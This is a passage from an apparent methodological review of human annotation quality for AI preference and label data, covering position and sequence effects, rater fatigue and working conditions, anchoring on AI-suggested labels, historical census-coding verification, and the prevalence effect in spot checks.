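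*PARIKSHA* (2024), an evaluation of AI answers in ten Indian languages, is more reassuring. The team repeated 10% of the pairs with the answers swapped, and the human verdicts stayed the same in over 90% of cases on average. Every model appeared in each position equally often, and annotators chose the two positions about equally often. They had to explain each choice aloud, which may have kept them reading the answers. Three people judged each pair, so if the verdicts are majority votes, individual raters probably changed their choices more often than the verdicts changed.

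Swapped repeats double the work. A cheaper method is to show each pair once, in random order, and estimate the effect of order from the whole dataset. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares places for advertisements inside AI answers, does this by adding a term to the Bradley-Terry formula. Without its allowance for ties, the formula becomes:

P(A over B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B + δ)

Here A is the answer that appears first. δ is zero if order has no effect and positive if the first answer has an advantage.

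### How large is the position effect?

The largest effect appears when programmers choose between pieces of code. Copilot Arena is a tool that shows two AI completions in the programmer's editor, one above the other, in random order. Arena, which hosts the tool's leaderboard, reported in 2024 that 82% of accepted completions were the top one. For two equally good completions, that corresponds to a δ of about 1.5, meaning the bottom completion would need a reward 1.5 points higher to be accepted equally often.

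Effort and habit explain part of this. Users accept the top completion with Tab, as in other coding tools, and the bottom one with Shift+Tab. Some may also assume that the tool puts its best suggestion first. *Grounded Copilot* (2022) reports that programmers observed using an earlier coding assistant treated its list of suggestions as a ranking. The 82% is therefore a poor guide to labelling forms in which both choices take one click.

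Arena argues that people read the completions, since they take a median of seven seconds to choose. This is weak evidence, because seven seconds is also enough time to read one completion and accept it. A comparison of two models is more convincing. Users accepted completions from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini Flash at almost the same rate in the top position (86.7% and 85%), but at very different rates in the bottom position (23.4% and 12.8%), so quality made a difference mainly for completions in the bottom position.

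*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) ranked ten models from 11,604 such votes and relied on random order to keep position from favouring any of them. Random order does this, but the position effect still makes the better model's lead look smaller, so it takes more votes to establish. A completion with a reward advantage of 1 would win 73% of comparisons if position had no effect. With a position effect (δ) of 1.5, it wins 92% from the top and 38% from the bottom, or 65% on average.

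Professionally collected preference data show a much smaller difference between positions, and its cause is uncertain. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5% (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024). Much of the difference came from pairs in which one answer was only slightly better. The researchers could not tell whether annotators favoured the answer they read last or whether stronger models had written more of the second answers.

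The same uncertainty affects *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a larger dataset built from the judgments of more than 6,400 annotators. On a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is), the average over 40,476 pairs was −0.003. The researchers take this as a sign of low position bias. But the average combines a lean toward the first answer in coding tasks (−0.128) with leans toward the second in the other three groups (0.023 to 0.042). The coding lean is small compared with the spread of individual preferences, but chance would rarely produce it over 8,857 pairs. An average near zero doesn't rule out position bias either, because the bias could be cancelled if strong models appeared more often in one position.

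Crowd workers may be more susceptible to presentation order than experts. In *Style Over Substance* (2023), several groups judged answers from 12 models. The paper reports that crowd workers clearly preferred the answer labelled "Assistant 1", and it does not list its expert annotators among the groups that shared this preference.

### The influence of the item just rated

A weak answer can make the next one look better by comparison. It can also lower the next score, because raters start from the score they just gave and adjust too little. In yes-or-no tasks, the gambler's fallacy may also lead a rater who has just said yes several times to feel that a no is due.

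Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, looked for these effects in existing datasets. They predicted each label from the rater's previous label and a gold label for the current item. If raters judged only the current item, the previous label would not help predict the current one once the gold label was known. A negative coefficient for the previous label suggests contrast or the gambler's fallacy, and a positive one suggests that raters keep their scores close to the last one they gave.

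Giving a label sometimes made workers more likely to give the same label next and sometimes less likely. In a task that asked which of two events happened first, the coefficient was −0.567 for workers who were at least 60% accurate, which in a logistic model means that giving one label cut the odds of repeating it next by about 43%. The effect was weaker when workers judged whether one sentence followed from another (−0.169). For ratings of emotion in news headlines, it disappeared among reliable workers. Each headline needed several different ratings, so workers answered other questions between one anger score and the next.

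Scores for machine translations shifted in the opposite direction. A sentence scored by one worker got a score 0.18 standard deviations higher when it followed a good translation than when it followed a bad one. Averaging the scores of 15 workers reduced the difference only to 0.12. Every worker had seen the sentences in the same order, so averaging did not cancel the effect. The regression may understate the effect, because the gold label for this dataset was an average of scores from workers who had seen that order.

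Mathur and colleagues recommend a separate random order for each worker. The influence of the previous item then varies between workers and behaves like noise, which averaging reduces. It still affects each individual label and may appear in the statistics as disagreement between raters. One annotator for the *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed that, after several highly subjective texts in a row, they became more alert to objectivity and gave the following texts lower subjectivity scores. Each annotator had a different random order, so this effect could explain some of the differences between their scores.

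*Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (Beck et al., 2024) found that judgments of hate speech and offensive language also depend on the order in which annotators see the texts. The order of the questions about each text matters too. In an earlier experiment by the same group, reported in *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), annotators labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first, 39.3% when the question about offensive language came first, and 41.3% when both were on one screen. Perhaps some raters who want to object to a tweet use the first label they are offered. The layout of the form would change the apparent amount of hate speech in a filter's training data by about seven percentage points.

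### Fatigue against practice

The scientific study of fading attention began during the Second World War, when the British psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators missed signals late in a watch. In his main experiments, published in 1948, participants watched a pointer move around a blank clock face one step per second. They had to press a key whenever it made a double step, which happened twelve times each half-hour. Over two hours, they missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each later one. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. Alternating half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest largely prevented it.

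A rise in misses can mean that people have become worse at seeing the signal or more reluctant to report it. In many later experiments false alarms fell along with hits, which suggests reluctance. Losses of discrimination appear mainly in fast tasks that require people to compare each signal with a standard held in memory. Greater reluctance can reduce the number of wrong labels. Suppose that by the afternoon the invented reviewer described earlier, who left 75 wrong labels in a batch of 1,000, has become more reluctant to flag anything. Sensitivity falls from 70% to 60% and specificity rises from 95% to 97.2%, while discriminability (d′) stays about the same. Misses rise from 30 to 40, but false alarms fall from 45 to 25, so 65 labels end up wrong instead of 75.

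Checking AI labels that are mostly right is more like Mackworth's task than comparing two answers is, because a comparison requires a decision every time. Reviewers also miss rare errors more easily, however alert they are. Reading breast scans is a similar job that has been studied more. In England, two readers examine each set of images. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016) ran a randomised trial with about 1.2 million women, in which the second reader examined half of the batches in reverse order. If attention faded through a batch, reversing the order would stop both readers from being least attentive on the same women, and the pair should find more cancers. Readers found cancer in 0.88% of women with the reversed order and 0.87% without it.

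A later analysis of the same readers, *Fatigue and Vigilance in Medical Experts Detecting Breast Cancer* (2024), found that accuracy improved over a batch. The readers became faster and raised fewer false alarms, with no significant change in the share of cancers they found. This is strong evidence against applying the laboratory pattern directly to skilled work. But the readers were specialists, and the median batch contained images from only 35 women, so the result doesn't cover a nine-hour shift of labelling.

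Some raters also improve during short labelling sessions. Mathur and colleagues divided their 100-sentence translation sessions into thirds. Among good workers, the coefficient for the previous score fell from 0.044 in the first third to 0.032 and then 0.015, probably because they began using the scale more consistently. Workers whose scores had failed the quality checks did not improve in this way. Reviewers in a Google DeepMind study of AI assistance also got better with practice. None of these results measures a rater's accuracy over a whole working day.

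Practice and fatigue can also cancel each other out, so a rater whose error rate stays flat over a session may be learning the task while getting tired. Breaks at random times help to separate the two, since fatigue should ease after a rest while skill should remain. Raters may also learn to save effort, which looks like fatigue but would continue after a rest. *Annotation Sensitivity* notes that survey respondents sometimes give incorrect answers to reduce the burden of a survey. Similarly, a rater who discovers that a tie requires no written explanation may choose more ties as the day goes on.

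### Time limits and working conditions

Journalists have provided most of the public evidence about the conditions in which people rate AI answers. In January 2023 TIME reported on workers in Kenya who labelled text for OpenAI through the outsourcing firm Sama, including descriptions of sexual abuse and violence. They were doing safety labelling rather than preference ranking. Workers said they handled 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, or one every two to four minutes, for take-home pay of roughly $1.32 to $2 an hour. Sama said it expected 70 passages a shift.

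Bloomberg reported in July 2023 that contractors checking answers from Google's chatbot sometimes had as little as three minutes for a task. At about 240 words a minute, reading two 300-word answers would take two and a half minutes, which would leave half a minute to check facts and decide. In September 2025 the Guardian described a rater for Google's AI products whose time limit had fallen from 30 minutes per task to 15.

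Raters' working conditions vary. *PARIKSHA* reports pay of 10 rupees per item, with each item taking about five minutes, and describes its partner's rates as several times the Indian minimum wage. Such reports show how some raters work but don't measure how many errors result. Unlike fatigue, a time limit that is too short affects the first item of the day as much as the last, so an audit that looked only for decline over a session would miss this effect.

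### The rater-state hypothesis

Harsh conditions might change what raters prefer as well as how carefully they read. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that raters under sustained strain come to favour answers that acknowledge feelings at once, validate the user unconditionally and delay practical advice. The paper presents a hypothesis and an audit plan, but no data yet.

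Its central argument is that averaging more labels does not remove the bias caused by strain. Suppose strain affects 20% of the labels on a certain kind of prompt and raises the chance of choosing the more comforting answer by 15 percentage points. The overall preference for that answer then shifts by 3 points (0.20 × 0.15), for example from 50% to 53%. Collecting more labels only makes the estimate of 53% more precise.

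This holds even when raters work independently. Shared conditions cause an additional problem, because people at the same vendor, with the same schedule and material, may give correlated labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk illustrate it with a standard formula from survey statistics, the design effect:

D = 1 + (n − 1)ρ

Here n is the number of raters in each group and ρ is the correlation between members of a group. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, D is 20.9, so 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. The correlation makes the estimate less certain but does not cause the 3-point shift. These figures are illustrative. Nobody has measured the correlation directly among preference raters. Most of the evidence on psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling.

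If the hypothesis is right, a rater's preference for unconditional validation should rise with the amount of distressing material they have seen. Testing this requires companies' private records of who rated what and when. Label patterns that stayed stable over time, after accounting for topic, model version and changes to the instructions, would be evidence against the hypothesis.

The more modest planned pilot would test whether software can reliably measure the predicted emotional style. It would use answers to 200 prompts, a quarter of them neutral, from three training stages of Tulu 3 8B, an open model. It cannot show how strain affects people, partly because GPT-4o rated the new comparisons in that model's preference training.

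Even clear evidence of drift would not show its cause. A rater who has read hundreds of messages from people in crisis may have become worn down or may have learned what such people find helpful, and either would change the labels in the same direction.

### What random order, session limits and repeats can detect

Random order prevents position from favouring one model and stops averages from being biased by raters all seeing items in the same sequence. To measure either effect, a team also has to record where each answer appeared and what the rater saw just before it. If a dataset has only one label per item, averaging can't remove the influence of an answer's position or of the item before it.

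Repeating items measures how consistent raters are, but the result depends on whether the answers keep their positions. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people returned after three days to judge 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer in 68.0% of cases. Slight preferences were less consistent, so the researchers used only strong ones to test their models. A rater who tends to choose the left-hand answer will seem more consistent if a repeated pair keeps its layout and less consistent if the answers swap places. A team needs both kinds of repeat to separate this position bias from general inconsistency.

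Having raters score the same items early and late in a session can reveal drift. If the scores change, only a comparison with gold labels can show whether the later judgments were worse.

Session limits are a precaution, and imposing them doesn't show whether long sessions reduce accuracy. Mackworth's half-hour turns support limits for monotonous checking, while the breast-screening results suggest that very short sessions could end just as reviewers reach their best. A team can find out which applies by randomly varying session length and comparing accuracy on gold-labelled items.

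All three methods can miss a condition that affects every rater equally all day. If all the raters have too little time, or have spent months on distressing material, their repeated ratings of an item may still agree and their error rates may stay constant from morning to evening. Checking a reward model against more labels from the same workforce would also miss the problem, because those labels would have the same bias. Detecting it requires people working under different conditions to rate the same items, ideally with the conditions assigned at random.

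## What happens when a reviewer sees the machine's label before judging?

A reviewer of AI feedback often sees the AI's label before judging, and everyone who reviews the same batch sees the same label. Reviewers could accept it too easily because of anchoring, where the first value a person sees pulls their later judgment toward it, and automation bias, where people trust a value too much because a machine produced it. A label from another person can also act as an anchor, so statistical offices faced this problem long before AI, when clerks checked other clerks' work. The offices measured how many errors the checkers missed, and researchers have since run similar experiments with AI labels.

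### What statistical offices found

Census forms contain answers in words, such as job titles, which clerks turn into numbers from an official list. Statisticians call this coding, and it is a form of labelling. Lyberg (1986), in *Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden*, writes that error rates of 10 to 20% are not unusual for occupation and industry. Offices therefore had a second clerk, the verifier, check some or all of the codes.

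As with AI labels, a check on a clerk's code could be dependent, meaning the checker saw that code, or independent. In independent verification, one or more other clerks coded the same item without seeing the first clerk's code, and a rule such as a majority vote decided which code to keep.

Dependent verifiers missed a large share of the errors. Statistics Sweden often used the rule of thumb that they would leave 50% of wrong codes unchanged. Harris's *An Overview of the Quality Control Program* reports that verifiers in the United States accepted as many as 70% of wrong codes in some cases and almost never changed a right code to a wrong one. Their sensitivity could therefore be as low as 30%, while their specificity was close to 100%. Dependent checks worked better for simple facts such as age and place of birth than for medical coding, which takes long training.

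A verifier like this makes the original work look better than it is. A verifier who misses half the wrong labels and never flags a correct one will report half the true error rate. In the Skywork audit described earlier, reviewers rejected about 13% of the model's objectivity labels. If the Swedish rule of thumb applied to these reviewers, the true error rate would be about 25%. Their actual miss rate is unknown, so this only illustrates how far off such an audit could be.

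In 1967, Statistics Sweden tested its own verifiers using forms from the 1965 census. Three especially skilled coders independently coded a sample, and their majority code served as the gold label. In one group of forms, verification had reduced errors in people's relationship to the head of their household from 19 to 9 in 1,147 codes (53%). It had reduced errors in industry, which needed a three-digit code, from 80 to 53 in 548 codes (34%). Industry was harder to code, with about nine times the error rate before verification, and verification removed a smaller share of its errors.

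Lyberg cautions that the method may exaggerate the verifiers' failures, because it counted a code as wrong even when one of the three skilled coders had chosen it. The three agreed on only 86% of the industry codes. Even so, the verification cost more than 20% as much as the original coding and left most of the industry errors uncorrected.

Lyberg also concludes that the best clerks should do the original coding rather than the checking. Suppose one group of clerks makes errors in 20% of cases and another in 10%, and verifiers from either group catch half of the errors. If the better group checks the weaker group's work, 10% of the codes end up wrong, compared with 5% when the roles are reversed. Managers resisted putting the better clerks on coding. The same arithmetic applies to AI labels. If reviewers remove a fixed share of errors, halving the AI judge's error rate also halves the errors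 left after review.

### Thirty lots of death certificates

The most detailed of these studies comes from the US National Center for Health Statistics, where coders classified the causes of death on almost two million certificates a year. For *A Methodological Study of Quality Control Procedures for Mortality Medical Coding*, Harris and French (1980) took 8,973 certificates that the office had already processed and had others recode them. These included ten of the office's better coders, who acted as dependent verifiers, and six experts. Harris and French used the codes from an expert who saw nobody else's codes as the best estimate of the truth.

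By this standard, the original coders had made 1,180 errors. The dependent verifiers found 811 of them and missed 369, or 31%. They also flagged 357 of the correct codes, or about 1.3%, so three in ten of the errors they reported were not errors. The misses and false alarms almost cancelled out, so the verifiers reported an error rate of 4.24%, very close to the best estimate of 4.27%. An office that looked only at this rate would have thought the check nearly perfect.

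The 357 false alarms are an exception to the usual finding that dependent verifiers rarely spoil good codes. These verifiers knew that researchers would study their work, and they had no deadline. In routine work in 1973, the office paid large cash awards for high output, hardly anyone reviewed the verifiers, and they had to retype only the records they changed, so agreeing was quicker than disagreeing. Some of the false alarms were harmless, because the verifiers could enter only one set of codes even where two were acceptable, and choosing the other acceptable set counted as an error.

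A miss rate of 31% is therefore probably close to the best that dependent verification could achieve on this task. Harris and French cite earlier studies with miss rates between 30% and 70%, depending on how difficult the coding was. According to the office's own records, the measured error rate rose from 2.5% for the 1973 data to 3.2% for the 1974 data when the office replaced dependent verification with independent coding by three people. The staff and instructions had hardly changed, so the new check probably found errors that the old one had missed.

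Seeing the codes seems to have affected the experts too. Each of the six worked on some batches while seeing two colleagues' codes and on others without seeing them, and together the experts covered every certificate under both conditions. After a correction for the experts' own mistakes, the original coders' error rate was 3.60% when the experts could see the codes and 4.27% when they could not. The correction depended partly on how many other coders agreed, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

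### An experiment with an AI's answers

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested these ideas on AI labels with 2,784 crowd workers in the United States. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. A statement appeared above each table, such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and the participant had to decide whether it was correct. (Scopes separate a company's direct emissions from those of its purchased electricity and the rest of its supply chain.) Experts had already established the correct values. The researchers wrote the "AI" answers themselves, which let them control where the errors appeared, and they based the errors on mistakes that language models had made on the same kind of table.

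The experiment varied three conditions at random. Half of the participants had to type the correct value whenever they called an answer wrong, while the others only had to click. The answers to the first three tables were either all correct or all incorrect. Half of the participants were told that the most accurate 10% would receive a bonus of £0.75, on top of the £1.95 that everyone earned.

The researchers scored the remaining seven tables, four with wrong AI answers and three with right ones. Undercorrection is the share of wrong answers that a participant accepted. Overcorrection is the share of right answers that a participant called wrong. Someone who accepts one of the four wrong answers and rejects one of the three right ones has an undercorrection rate of 25% and an overcorrection rate of 33%. These rates equal one minus sensitivity and one minus specificity, respectively.

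Having to supply the right value made people flag fewer answers. They accepted more of the wrong answers but rejected fewer of the right ones. Their overall accuracy was 68% with the extra work and 66% without it, a difference that disappeared in a statistical model that accounted for age, attitudes and other factors. The requirement seems to have made participants more reluctant to flag answers, but no worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. As in the earlier example of the reluctant reviewer, this might even leave fewer wrong labels overall, but more of the AI's own errors would remain. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the labels and another correct those the first group flags, so that nobody saves work by accepting a label.

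The kind of error made a much larger difference:

| What was wrong with the AI's answer | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|
| A misspelt number, such as two confused digits | 82% |
| A number from the wrong year or scope | about 77% |
| A number that broke the rules for what counts | 31% |

People could spot the first two kinds by comparing the answer with the table. To spot the third, they had to understand the definitions printed at the bottom of every screen. Participants also did badly when a right answer looked wrong. The AI's answer for a table from BlackBerry was correct, but only 21% of participants judged it correctly. Recognizing that it was right took knowledge of two ways of accounting for purchased electricity. Trust in the AI can't explain that failure, since trusting it would have given the right result. Participants may also have missed some of the rule-breaking errors because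 they lacked the necessary knowledge. There were only ten tables, so the figures for each type of error also depend on which tables were used.

The bonus had no meaningful effect. It may have been too small or too hard to win, or participants may already have been trying as hard as they could. First impressions made no measurable difference either. People who had just seen three wrong answers treated the next seven much like people who had seen three right ones. The researchers had expected an effect, partly because Nourani and colleagues found in 2021 that users relied more on a system when they saw its strengths before its weaknesses. Participants may have judged each table separately, or they may have arrived with firm opinions about AI that three examples could not change. The result is only weak evidence of how a reviewer would behave after approving a thousand correct labels in a row.

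Opinions about AI did predict performance. A week before the task, some participants had answered six questions about AI and automation, and the more sceptical half of them were more accurate. They accepted fewer wrong answers but also rejected more right ones. The pattern remained after allowing for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task. But only 1,230 participants, or 44%, had taken the survey, and those who hadn't performed like those who were more favourable to AI. Attitudes also can't be randomly assigned, so some other trait could explain the difference. If the link is real, AI researchers who review their own systems may miss more errors than outsiders, because they tend to think well of AI.

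Response times would not have revealed careless checking. Participants spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong answers and 55 on right ones, and their average time was the same whether or not they judged an answer correctly.

The researchers acknowledge that the experiment had no group that worked without AI answers. It therefore shows which errors people miss when they check an AI's answer, but not how many of those errors they would have avoided by reading the table on their own.

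### Labels with more than one defensible answer

Two other experiments, both on tasks that call for interpretation, did include people who worked without suggestions. In the larger one, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 crowd workers labelled excerpts from recorded group conversations. The main dataset contained 200 excerpts in which New Yorkers discussed the pandemic and vaccination. Five people labelled each excerpt, and they could attach any of 20 labels, such as mistrust of vaccines or the influence of family and friends.

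A control group saw only the text. A second group also saw a list of suggested labels from GPT-4 (the November 2023 version), a third saw the same list with a note that it came from AI, and a fourth found GPT-4's choices already highlighted on the form. The researchers then counted how many of GPT-4's labels the workers had also chosen:

| Workers who had to choose the label | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
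|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Telling people that the suggestions came from AI made little difference. Highlighting the labels in advance produced the most unanimous choices. The effect was somewhat weaker with suggestions from another model, Llama 3.1 70B. Of its labels, 65% had the support of at least three workers.

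These changes would affect a researcher's conclusions by making a rare motive look fairly common. Without suggestions, a majority of workers found only four excerpts in which people said they had based their vaccination decision on data. With GPT-4's suggestions, a majority found 19.

It is not clear which number is closer to the truth. With 20 labels to keep in mind, workers can easily overlook one that fits, and a suggestion may remind them of it. Workers reported understanding the task better with suggestions, and they did no worse on test questions about it. But the experiment had no expert gold labels, so Schroeder and colleagues could not tell useful reminders from mistaken ones.

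Using the assisted labels to evaluate the model is a clearer mistake. The researchers scored GPT-4 with F1, which falls when a model adds labels that people did not choose or omits labels that they did. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 when compared with labels from workers who had seen no suggestions, and 0.79 when compared with labels from workers who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when the workers had seen Llama's suggestions, although neither model had improved. An increase this large could put an AI judge well above a threshold like the one in the Singapore system, although that system uses a slightly different version of F1.

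Workers in the New York data took longer with the suggestions, averaging between 66 and 91 seconds per item, compared with 54 seconds without them. Part of the increase may come from an extra question asking whether the suggestions were helpful.

In *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024), four specialists in international policy labelled each paragraph of interviews about AI policy in India, using a list of 20 topics. Each expert labelled one interview alone and another with suggestions from GPT-4 (the January 2024 version), and each interview went to one expert with suggestions and one without. Agreement between the experts and GPT-4, measured by Cohen's kappa, averaged 0.44 without suggestions and 0.72 with them. Reading speed rose from 96 to 225 words a minute with suggestions, excluding one expert who was slowed by interruptions.

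Every expert agreed with GPT-4 more when its suggestions were visible, but the increase in kappa was 0.03 for one and 0.55 for another. The expert with the smallest increase also worked nearly four times as fast with suggestions, so working faster did not necessarily mean deferring more to the model. Choi and colleagues report an extremely small p-value, but their test treats about 176 paragraphs per condition as independent observations, although they came from only four people and four documents. The direction of the effect is convincing because it was the same for all four experts, but its size is highly uncertain.

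In an earlier stage of the study, the four experts drew up the list of topics. Two started from a list of 22 that GPT-4 had written, mostly merged or removed entries, and ended with 12. The other two worked without it and ended with 27. The four then agreed on a final list of 20, which included five topics that GPT-4 had missed, such as policing and surveillance. Two people per group is too few to measure the effect of starting from GPT-4's list, but the result suggests a risk for AI-written rubrics. A reviewer who checks the criteria one by one may approve them all without noticing that an important one is missing.

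### Students who corrected the machine

A German experiment had more favourable results. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*, Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021) randomly divided 21 social science students into three groups of seven. The students judged whether Twitter posts supported, rejected or merely commented on government measures against the pandemic, or were unrelated to them. One group worked without suggestions. The second saw suggested labels from a version of BERT, a much smaller language model from 2018, that the team had trained on 200 expert-labelled posts. The third started with the same suggestions, but the model then learned from each student's own labels.

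On 60 test posts with expert labels, the students who worked alone were right 71% of the time, compared with 91% for those with fixed suggestions and 83% for those with updated suggestions. Agreement within the groups was also higher with suggestions. Fleiss' kappa was 0.48 for students working alone, 0.78 with fixed suggestions and 0.65 with updated ones. The students accepted roughly 70% of the suggestions in both halves of the task, so they did not become more trusting over time, and they corrected many of the rest. Most often they changed "comment" to "unrelated", for example on a post about the model Naomi Campbell travelling in a protective suit, where the word "measures" had apparently triggered the computer's label.

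These results show that people don't simply approve whatever they see, but are weaker evidence that people catch wrong suggestions. The test posts came from the 200 posts that the team had used to build the model, so the suggestions were right 97% of the time for the group with fixed suggestions. A student who accepted every suggestion would have scored 97%, higher than the group's 91%. The model was right only about 68% of the time on posts it had not seen in training. Students therefore had the most errors to catch on the new posts, but those posts had no expert labels, so nobody knows how many errors the students missed.

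The team also excluded one student who had accepted almost every suggestion after less than a second on each post. This was a sensible way to protect the dataset, but it removed the clearest case of uncritical acceptance from the results.

The results from the German students and the crowd workers who checked emissions tables conflict less than they seem to. Both groups corrected errors that are easy to see at a glance, such as two swapped digits or a joke about a celebrity. But participants in the emissions experiment missed most of the errors that take specialist knowledge to recognize.

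### Why agreement rises without better labels

Developers often take agreement between reviewers as a sign of quality. That makes sense when the reviewers work independently, because their mistakes are unrelated and they will rarely all make the same one. But if they have all seen the same machine label, they may agree because they copied it.

A small calculation shows how misleading this can be. Take questions with two possible answers, and three reviewers who are each right 80% of the time on their own. Now show them a machine's label that is also right 80% of the time. Suppose each reviewer, independently of the others, accepts it without thinking in 60% of cases and otherwise judges alone:

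| | Without the label | With the label |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each reviewer | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement between two reviewers | 68% | 80% |
| Majority votes that are wrong | 10.4% | 16.6% |

Individual accuracy stays the same because the machine is exactly as accurate as the reviewers. Agreement rises because some of the reviewers' answers now come from the same label. But the majority vote gets worse because it can correct only mistakes that reviewers make independently. In this example, when the machine's label is wrong, each reviewer has a 32% chance of being right, and the majority is wrong about three times out of four.

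Showing reviewers the same suggested label turns random error into bias. As evidence, *Bias in the Loop* cites a 2010 study by Fort and Sagot, in which errors were more systematic and less random when people corrected a machine's labels than when they labelled from scratch.

If the machine is much more accurate than the reviewers, copying its labels improves both agreement and accuracy, as it did on the German test posts. But agreement looks much the same when copying doesn't improve accuracy, so only gold labels from people who have not seen the machine's labels can show whether the reviewers' labels have improved.

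### Judging before the label appears

One remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the machine's label. *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) describes how Duolingo, the language-learning company, used a version of this to decide what short texts in eleven languages reveal about the speaker, such as age, gender or diet. One trained annotator per language judged the texts before anyone considered a model's output. A senior expert then audited some labels at random and reviewed selected cases where the model and the annotator disagreed. If a case remained unclear, the annotator's label stood.

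Gao and colleagues chose this order because of the two experiments with GPT-4 suggestions, but they did not compare it with the usual order, so their dataset does not show how much it helps. Models also influenced the work in other ways. GPT-4o had helped develop the annotators' guidelines, and the senior expert presumably knew the model's answer when deciding the disputed cases.

If a reviewer records a judgment before seeing the machine's label for an item, that label cannot have influenced the first answer. A team can use these first answers to measure agreement between reviewers or the accuracy of an AI judge. If the reviewer then sees the label and can change the answer, the team should keep both versions. Comparing them with gold labels would show whether people change their minds mostly when the machine is right. None of the experiments described here tested whether committing to an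 answer first makes the final one better. It could also make people less willing to change a wrong answer when the machine's label is right.

When reviewers answer independently, somebody also has to settle their disagreements with the machine. Suppose a reviewer and a machine each label 1,000 items that have two possible answers, with 90% accuracy and unrelated errors. They will disagree on 180 items, and another person will have to check all of them to find the 90 that the machine got wrong. Ten more machine errors will go unnoticed because the reviewer made the same mistake. On preference pairs, where two people often agree only about 60% of the time, four pairs in ten might need a third opinion.

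In the death-certificate study, Harris and French compared the original codes with those of a second, independent coder and found differences in 2,055 of 27,952 cases. If an expert had settled only these differences, the original coders' estimated error rate would have been 3.05%, well below the best estimate of 4.27%, because both coders sometimes entered the same wrong code. A second coder who works independently isn't influenced by the first label, but both coders can still misread the same handwriting or misunderstand the same rule. An AI judge and a reviewer who work from the same ambiguous guideline could also misunderstand it in the same way.

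Statistical offices found ways to reduce the expense. The National Center for Health Statistics originally had three people code each item in its samples. From 1982 it used two, and called in a third only if they disagreed. This change and smaller samples cut the annual cost of measuring quality in three medical coding operations by 75%, according to Harris. But the smaller samples were less likely to expose a bad batch.

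Hiding an AI label slows reviewers down only if seeing it saves them time. It saved the crowd workers none, but the policy experts worked 2.3 times as fast with it. Suppose 10% of labels are wrong. In the time an expert needs to judge 1,000 labels independently, they could check 2,300 with the machine's answer in view. Those 2,300 contain 230 errors, so an expert who misses half of them still finds 115. An expert who judged 1,000 independently without making a mistake would find 100.

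Showing the label can therefore be the better choice when the only aim is to correct as many errors as possible, but it is a poor way to measure how good the labels are. The faster expert would have flagged 115 of 2,300 labels and reported an error rate of 5%, while an accurate expert who judged independently would have reported the true rate of 10%.

A team can hide the machine's label on a random portion of the items and show it on the rest. The hidden portion gives a fairer estimate of the error rate. The team can also measure how strongly the label influences reviewers by comparing how often they choose the machine's answer when they see it and when they don't. If the AI has produced a list of criteria instead of a label, reviewers can write down what they would look for before they open the AI's list, which gives them a chance to notice what it leaves out.

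## What can a spot check show when errors are rare?

Checking a random sample with the machine's labels hidden gives a fairer estimate of how many labels are wrong, but a few reviewer mistakes can distort that estimate when errors are rare. If one label in fifty is wrong, a sample of 100 contains about two errors, so the estimate depends on whether the reviewer notices those two and how many of the other 98 they flag by mistake. People also tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Statisticians can correct for a reviewer's mistakes if they know how often the reviewer makes them, but the corrected estimate may still be too imprecise to act on.

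### The prevalence effect

Most of the evidence comes from people searching images. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues gave people an artificial baggage-screening task. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that participants missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this rise in misses the prevalence effect. Later experiments found it in searches for letters, road hazards, skin lesions and breast cancers, and trained radiologists and airport screeners show it too.

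Targets that almost never appear may be the hardest to catch. In a game about screening luggage, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The rare items were different from the common ones, so some may have been harder to see. People checking AI labels could have a similar problem, because a batch with an overall error rate of 2% may contain a particular kind of error only once in a thousand labels.

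The effect seems to have several causes. People give up a search sooner when they rarely find anything, and they want stronger evidence before they report a target. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that they also sometimes get used to answering "nothing here" and press the button too fast. Wanting stronger evidence is partly reasonable. Suppose a reviewer notices an oddity in a label that is three times as common among wrong labels as among right ones. If half of all labels are wrong, this one has a 75% chance of being wrong. If 2% are wrong, the chance is only about 6%, so leaving the label alone is usually correct. A reviewer who reasons this way makes fewer mistakes overall but finds fewer errors.

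A majority vote may not help, because the effect pushes everyone in the same direction. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or non-cancerous. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of them on average, even though they knew the percentage. Combining seven students' answers by majority vote raised the miss rate further, because voting improves accuracy only when each voter is right more than half the time.

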